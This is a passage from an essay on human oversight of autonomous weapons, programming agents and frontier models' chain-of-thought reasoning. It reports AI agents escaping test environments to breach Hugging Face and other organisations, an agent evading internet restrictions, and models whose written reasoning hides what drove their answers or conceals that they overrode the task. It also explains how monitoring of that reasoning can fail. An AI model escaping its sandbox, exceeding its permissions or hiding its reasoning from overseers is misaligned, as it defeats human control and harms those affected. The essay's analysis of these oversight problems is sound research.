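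Now suppose the manufacturer adds a camera and a neural network that calls off the attack if it recognises civilians. The munition may track the commander's reasons better, because it can respond to people near the radar. But tracing becomes harder, because she no longer knows when it will attack. An opaque addition can therefore make a weapon safer on average and still weaken a person's claim to control it. She could recover some of that understanding through thorough tests in similar places, or through sending the new munition only where the old one would have been acceptable.

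Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are more useful than simply requiring a human in the loop, because they apply to designers and commanders as well as to the operator. They do not specify how well a system must track reasons or how much a commander must understand, so lawmakers would have to decide both.

### Speed, lost signals and the laws of war

The best argument for autonomy is speed. Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 20 kilometres away, flying towards it at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 67 seconds, which leaves an officer less than seven seconds to approve each interception. In cases like this, the Department of Defense's older directive on autonomous weapons allowed supervised systems to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but not to select people as targets. Mistakes are still possible, but an object flying at a warship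 at that speed is unlikely to be civilian.

Another argument for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and the drone must then turn back, crash or continue by itself. This matters greatly in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A drone that continues can finish an attack on a tank its operator has already chosen, or it can look for a new target. The older American directive prohibited remotely operated weapons from choosing new targets when communications failed. That distinction still seems sensible, because in the first case a person has at least judged the target.

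Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further and argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed. It does not panic or take revenge, and it could report abuses by the soldiers beside it. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against coded legal rules and block any that broke them.

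Human soldiers commit atrocities, so autonomous weapons should be compared with them, not with perfect conduct. But a governor can enforce a rule against attacking civilians only if another part of the system has identified the civilians correctly. The law also prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Deciding what is excessive requires judgment about the particular situation, and as with a criminal sentence, nobody can write down the right answer in advance for a program to check.

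No one has outcome evidence for Arkin's claim comparable to the breast screening trial. An army can test interceptors by firing them at practice missiles and counting the misses, but it cannot randomly assign villages to human soldiers or robots. It can learn only a limited amount from exercises with actors about how frightened people behave in a real war. A weapon with a good record might also do worse once the enemy adapted. For now, outsiders often cannot establish how far people were involved in particular attacks, as Anews notes.

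Some objections would remain even if the machines were accurate. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calls machines that can kill without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", as quoted in Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow*. His objection is close to Weizenbaum's objection to delegating a judge's decisions, and it is stronger for attacks on people than for the interception of missiles. Those who hold it have to accept that acting on it could lead to more deaths if Arkin is right.

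### Trained judgment

Wood and Rebera think that people with good practical judgment can use opaque weapons responsibly. By this judgment they mean an ability, developed through experience and character, to see what matters in a situation without following a rule. For example, a person might hesitate on seeing that an enemy soldier is bathing, a detail that a system may miss even when it correctly identifies him as a lawful target.

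They argue that commanders should, by default, not deploy an opaque system. A commander should first look for a predictable system or a subordinate who can do the job. But a commander's capacity for judgment is limited, and she makes worse decisions when she is tired or overloaded. They imagine a commander facing a growing force of drones and ground vehicles, who can cope for now but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. It may then be responsible to let an opaque system sort the surveillance data, launch interceptors at preset triggers, or handle incoming missiles and drones entirely, so that she can think about everything else. She should limit where and for how long the system operates, and she should not use it if she doesn't understand it well enough to set those limits.

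This moves the important human decision to a time when the commander can still think, which answers part of Bainbridge's objection to asking people to monitor fast machines. But the commander also has to judge how tired she is, and tired people are not good at that. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled operator to an animal handler who learns to read an animal's behaviour. The comparison is appealing, but a software update can make what the operator has learned out of date. They acknowledge that developers may retrain models within weeks, before anyone can fully review them. An operator also may not see a weapon's worst mistakes, as a handler would see an animal's, because they may happen beyond radio range.

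They say that many of the qualities they value cannot be quantified. Even so, an army could test the resulting decisions by giving commanders systems with hidden faults during exercises and recording how often the commanders restrict or refuse to use them. Without such evidence, outsiders would find it hard to check whether a commander's judgment deserves confidence.

### American policy and the Anthropic dispute

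The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's current directive on them, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures rarer and less serious. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). "Appropriate" could mean that a person must approve an attack, can veto it, or only activates the weapon.

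The directive also requires weapons to have performed reliably under realistic conditions, according to a summary by the supplier Carahsoft. Senior officials must review some weapons, but Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles from this review if they target equipment and not people. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers, and called for national laws on such weapons.

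The policy is moving towards more autonomy. A presidential memo in June 2026 ordered an updated directive, which the Pentagon does not appear to have published yet. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April without public disclosure. The doctrine sets out an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would mean that people veto actions instead of approving them. It also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical decisions.

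Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, but refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the surveillance would violate people's rights. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, insisted that the military be able to use Claude for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. The Pentagon maintained that private companies should not be able to constrain military action.

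In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which threatened its business with both the Pentagon and military contractors. Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation in March, writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns, as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she struck down that designation as "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its views.

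In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case required a bad motive, but the majority read the other law as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

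Both sides argued that the model might be unreliable. Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong target, and the government feared that it would refuse an order. Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. A supplier's warning about its own product deserves weight because the supplier knows a good deal about where the product fails. But a contract clause is a weak safeguard, since the military can buy from a competitor. Voters also did not choose the company to decide how their country fights.

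### The Geneva conference

The conference in November 2026 reviewed options under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

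About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relays a Reuters report. AP reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing these weapons. Existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, so governments also disagree about whether new rules are necessary.

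The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It argues that armies cannot reliably protect civilians unless they can predict and limit a weapon's effects. Under a ban on unpredictable weapons, an army would need good evidence of what an opaque machine-learned system would attack. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty before the weapons became established in military practice.

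The states instead agreed on a mandate for 2027 and 2028. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of government experts will work on an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, Anews reports.

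The experts agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference, so they have a text to work from. If the consensus rule blocks progress again, supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state could veto a treaty. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee vote there. But a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, which might well include those with the most advanced weapons.

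## Programming: from code suggestions to autonomous agents

In about four years, programmers have gone from accepting suggested lines of code to leaving AI agents to work alone, sometimes for hours. They produce far more code than before, but the increase in finished software is much smaller. They also read less of the code. At one company that opened its records to researchers, the number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The records show no resulting drop in quality, although some kinds of damage would not appear in them.

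### What the programmer still reads

GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely used tool that suggested code as a programmer typed. It was almost pure augmentation, because the programmer read each suggestion and accepted or ignored it.

AI agents for programming became common in early 2025. A programmer types an instruction such as "fix the export button", and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail. On a cautious setting, it asks permission before each action. Later agents work unattended and return a pull request, a set of changes that other programmers can inspect before merging it into the shared code. One person can now run several agents at once, and some agents delegate work to other agents.

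| Stage | What the machine does | What the person usually reads |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Suggests the next line or so | Each suggestion before accepting it |
| Agent that asks first | Edits files and runs commands, one approval at a time | Each proposed action, at least in principle |
| Agent that works alone | Plans, writes and tests a whole change | The finished change |
| Many agents | Carry out several tasks in parallel | Summaries, test results and some of the changes |

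Long unattended runs were still rare at the start of 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds per turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). That is close to the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960. But decisions about how to do something, such as where to store a password, can easily create security holes. Each instruction in these sessions produced an average of about 2,400 words of output, which would take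 ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

Some companies' own figures suggest that AI now writes most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and in April 2025 that well over 30 per cent involved AI suggestions. Google's share is probably much higher now.

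Anthropic also says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. All these figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

### How much more software

The widest study of the gains is by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The number of commits, which are saved sets of related changes, rose by 40 per cent with code completion. It rose by 140 per cent once developers also used agents that they supervised, and by 180 per cent once they added agents that worked alone. The gains shrank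 at each step towards a product that people could use:

| Output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each step, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. If code increases by a factor of A while that human work stays the same, their estimates imply that output at the next step grows by a factor of

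[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly output depends on the amount of code. A θ of 0.5 means that 1 per cent more code gives about 0.5 per cent more output. Doubling the code then raises output by 21 per cent, and ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent. No amount of code could raise it further, because people would have no time to deal with the rest. The limit would rise if the company hired more reviewers or if the code needed less review.

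The study largely misses software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. New apps became more common in most of the four app stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found a larger gain inside one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026 the number had risen to 2.31 times its earlier level. The median change also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

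AI may not have caused the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain from AI was 1.46 times. Using two stricter methods, they estimated the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

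Randomised evidence would be better, but it is becoming harder to collect. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment, it judged the new data unreliable, largely because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thinks developers probably gain more from the tools now than they did in 2025. It seems safe to conclude that AI speeds up programming, but the gain in useful software is much smaller than the gain in code.

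### Twice the changes, half the time

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week to review 20 changes, or 30 minutes each. If the number of changes doubles and the hours stay the same, each gets 15 minutes. If the changes also grow from 35 to 61 lines, as the median did at the company He and colleagues studied, the time per line falls from 51 seconds to 15. To keep reading at the old pace, the reviewer would need about 35 hours a week.

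The number of pull requests at that company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of changes they examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that someone approved without comment stayed at about half.

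Even so, developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. Perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary, or automated review was good enough to replace it. But these measures are best at catching faults that show up quickly, and could miss a rare security flaw or code that becomes hard to maintain two years later. Driverless cars raise the same problem, because a good record on common crashes is weak evidence about rare ones.

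Evidence from open-source projects also points to less human review, though not uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects used in AI research and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally. For a group labelled "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for such contributors in early 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

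AI-written code can take people more work to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion.

One response is to have AI review the code. Anthropic does this for its own code and estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That is useful, but the reviewer would have missed the rest. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes. An automated reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. People learn how the system works by reviewing each other's code, and they need that knowledge when it breaks.

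### Approval fatigue

Requiring an agent to ask permission before every action may not keep a person in charge, because people who answer dozens of such requests a day often stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most commands are harmless and an attentive person would also approve nearly all of them.

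In an experiment described in the same article, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

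In the experiment, human approval would also have added little to the automated check. The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also defending a decision to make the automated check the default, and the comparison leaves out how often the check stopped harmless commands. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

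In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces more than anyone can follow, so its user starts to approve actions by habit. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at spotting mistakes, as Bainbridge expected of industrial operators. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train new models on them, the models may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a working product.

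Data on real use support part of their argument. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, observing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

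The Decoder's caution seems right, because a higher rate of interruption doesn't show that people catch more errors. In about a third of interruptions, users supply missing technical information or corrections, but 17 per cent happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already has enough help to carry on alone. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to find.

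Programmers still exercise judgment, though. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Programmers know something about the choices in a plan and care about them, which is usually not true of one more routine command. The evidence for fatigue within a session is therefore fairly strong, but it does not establish a lasting loss of skill. To test for that, researchers would have to follow programmers for years and regularly ask them to find faults without help.

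Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise. Their recommended remedies include regular breaks and practice without AI. Those might help, but having agents ask for approval only for choices that matter would address the fatigue more directly.

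### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Some of the breaches happened as early as April.

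No one approved the attack in either case, and an approval step would have helped little because staff did not know that the agents could reach the outside world. In response, the developers tightened their controls. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, while Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

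In September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. The company paused training and other work that let its most capable models use software tools, and said it would resume training only with additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

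Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that blaming such failures on the agents' autonomy hides the people who set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. Their argument fits these cases well. Although nobody at Anthropic decided to attack three organisations, people there chose how to set up the tests, and the company can explain and correct those choices.

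### The proposal to stop short of full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), published more than a year before the attack on their company, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued against building such agents at all. They ranked systems by how much control the user gives up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits set by people.

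They argued that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, because an error can spread further before anyone notices. As a warning, they cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. They preferred partly autonomous agents that leave people some control.

A practical objection is that the boundary of full autonomy is hard to find. Programming agents already write and run their own code, and whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how well their limits hold. The agents that reached Hugging Face were supposed to be confined, so by design they were not fully autonomous.

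Another objection is that autonomy is a poor measure of danger. An agent that works alone for a day on a copy of some files, offline, may be safer than one that asks permission for every command on a bank's live database. Human approval can also be worse than an automated check, as Anthropic's experiment suggests. These points count against merely requiring a person to click "yes", but they do not defeat the proposal, because developers can also keep control by limiting what an agent can reach.

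Developers also worry that if they hold back, less careful competitors will not. That is a good reason for a rule that applies to everyone, though such a rule would be hard to enforce because anyone can connect a freely available model to software tools. The most defensible part of the proposal is that an agent should not be able to change its own limits, and that someone outside the development team should check that it can't.

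### The economic case for augmentation

Even perfectly safe agents might be bad for people who work for a living. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that too much AI research aims to imitate people. A machine that does a person's work can replace that person, who then loses bargaining power. Wealth and political influence move to the machines' owners, and everyone else becomes less able to change the arrangement, which is why he calls it a trap. If a machine instead helps people do things they could not do before, they remain necessary and can demand a share of the gains.

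Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation limits what technology can achieve. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines or computers. Most progress since then has come from doing new things. He argues that researchers, businesses and governments nevertheless have too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital.

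Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, makes a related case that governments and companies should favour tools that make workers more capable, for example by giving an electrician expert help with an unfamiliar fault. He and Pascual Restrepo argue that automation takes tasks away from workers but can also raise demand for their labour if it makes production much cheaper, and that new technology can create tasks that need people. In their account, workers fare worst with what they call "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout tills, which replace staff without saving much. Acemoglu regards the direction of technology as a choice that taxes, research funding and workers' influence can change.

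In programming, the same agent can augment an accountant and compete with the programmer she used to hire, so the choice isn't simply between two kinds of tool. In Anthropic's data, people who seemed to know little about the task reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those with at least moderate knowledge, so agents seem to complement knowledge of a subject. But people outside software jobs succeeded almost as often as those in them (26 and 30 per cent), which suggests that agents partly replace the ability to write code. Even a tool that only helps programmers may lead a company to employ fewer of them, unless cheaper software greatly increases demand for it.

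Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from workers to society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers, which gives both a reason to look after people's interests. As AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, even if every system does what its owner wants. A state that can live on taxes from automated companies could, like one that lives on oil, come to have less need of its citizens' consent. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies that own the AI could use their wealth to influence politics too.

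This is a forecast about whole societies, and no current data can confirm it. People could keep power without working if they kept their votes and owned a share of the machines, as pensioners do now. But those protections depend on institutions that people would have to defend with less economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues are also right that influence can shrink without anyone deciding it should. For example, the software company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output and ended up accepting a third of its changes without human review.

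### Young workers

If AI is already replacing people, beginners are likely to be among the first affected, because companies often give them the well-defined tasks that agents do best. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tested this in 2025 with records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and did not appear where they mostly used it to augment their own work. In August 2026 the researchers put the gap at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement.

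Sceptics reply that interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so young programmers would have struggled even without AI. The researchers partly answered this by comparing workers within the same company and repeating the analysis without technology firms. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations, but their data predate the widespread use of agents. The Yale Budget Lab reported in 2025 that the mix of jobs in the American economy was not changing unusually fast, which is compatible with losses confined to a small group of young workers. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap, but nobody has established how much.

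Even a modest fall in hiring could weaken oversight. Programmers learn to recognise bad code largely by writing it, having a colleague find the fault, and fixing it. A company that stops hiring beginners because agents do their work will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, when it may have far more code to check.

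## Frontier language models: readable reasoning and outside inspection

A programmer can read the code an agent writes, but the code rarely shows why the agent wrote it that way. To find out, developers of frontier models (the most capable language models) read the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it works toward an answer. This text helped investigators reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. But it can omit what led the model to its answer, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it reveals less in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier models. Outside evaluators have since begun to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of them can stop a release.

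### Why the working is worth reading

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through its layers once, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before it has to write something. It can carry out more steps by writing down an intermediate result and using that text as input for later passes. Asked for 47 × 36 + 58 × 29, a model might write that the first product is 1,692 and the second 1,682, then add them to get 3,374. If it can't do the whole sum in one pass, it needs to write those two numbers down, and a reader can check them.

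On a hard enough task, the chain of thought is part of the computation, which makes it better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterward. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier research for the claim that such tasks force models to reveal their reasoning. On an easy task, a model can settle the answer in a single pass and then write a justification that played no part in reaching it. A reader often can't tell from the text which happened.

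### How often the working leaves out the cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't observe that process directly, so they change something in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions its influence. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and rationalise it, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024).

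Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in 2025. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

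This test is hard for chains of thought to pass, because a model can follow a hint with almost no computation and without needing to write about it. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

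*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, published in October 2026, gives the newest percentages. It studied models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1 per cent of its chains of thought on "opposing sources", Claude Sonnet argued that the document was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the task. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 81.3 per cent of its chains classed as faithful. Someone who read only Claude's reasoning might find it responsible, and would need the original instruction to see that the model had replaced the task. These are not the latest models, and the figures measure something different from Chen's, so they don't show whether faithfulness has improved since 2025.

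Such comparisons are difficult in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the standards researchers use to validate faithfulness measures are still tied to particular tasks. For safety, a more practical property is monitorability, the extent to which a reader can detect misconduct from the text. Text can be monitorable without fully describing the computation, just as a bank's fraud team can detect a theft without knowing everything the clerk was thinking, provided that the records show it. But faithfulness doesn't guarantee monitorability. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

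### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Writing out its reasoning is an inefficient way for a language model to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it may consist of thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model passes such numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. This lets it keep more information between steps, but people can't read the steps.

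Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried a simple version in 2024. They fed the numbers from the model's last layer straight back in as the next input, without first converting them into a word. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this raised accuracy on one set of logic puzzles from about 78 to 97 per cent, in fewer steps than written reasoning took. But accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from about 43 to 34 per cent.

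OpenAI has used a related method in Astra, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026). A looped transformer passes its intermediate values through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them four times, it does 120 layers' worth of computation per token, with no extra weights and no extra text for a person to read.

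Kahn cites unnamed studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Hidden steps also make it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on the reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so its design is a partial move towards latent reasoning.

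### The plea to preserve readable reasoning

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, including Pachocki, asked developers not to lose this source of information by accident. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), called it "a new and fragile opportunity" and argued that models which reason in human language give overseers a chance to notice an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it.

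They saw several ways to lose that chance. Longer training that rewards only correct answers could make a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary language. Training that rewards good-looking reasoning could teach a model to write whatever scores well. New designs could move the reasoning out of the text. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They recommended monitoring as an addition to other safeguards and did not claim that it would catch everything.

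One objection is that competition will erode such restraint. If the savings Kahn reports hold for frontier models, a company that sticks to an ordinary design would need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2025 paper, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He wants an industry standard with technical specifications, but it would help only if outsiders could check a model's design, which companies treat as a trade secret.

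Others object that readable reasoning gives false assurance. *Position* (2026), a paper about making models consistent with their own explanations, calls chains of thought "imprecise, fragile, and misleading" as monitoring tools. The Claude results in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* support this worry, because a plausible justification may reassure a reader more than no justification would. *Position* suggests a useful check, which is to change the factor in the question that the chain of thought presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. This tests the explanation against the model's behaviour and resembles the reruns that the EU's Court of Justice suggested for credit decisions.

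The objection holds for innocent-looking text but is weaker for incriminating text. If a model writes that it will break a rule, a monitor has good reason to intervene, even if the rest of the text is unreliable. The absence of suspicious text is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore concludes that developers can't yet build a robust safety case on this kind of monitoring. They would also have to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe through reasoning it doesn't write down.

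### What OpenAI reported about Astra

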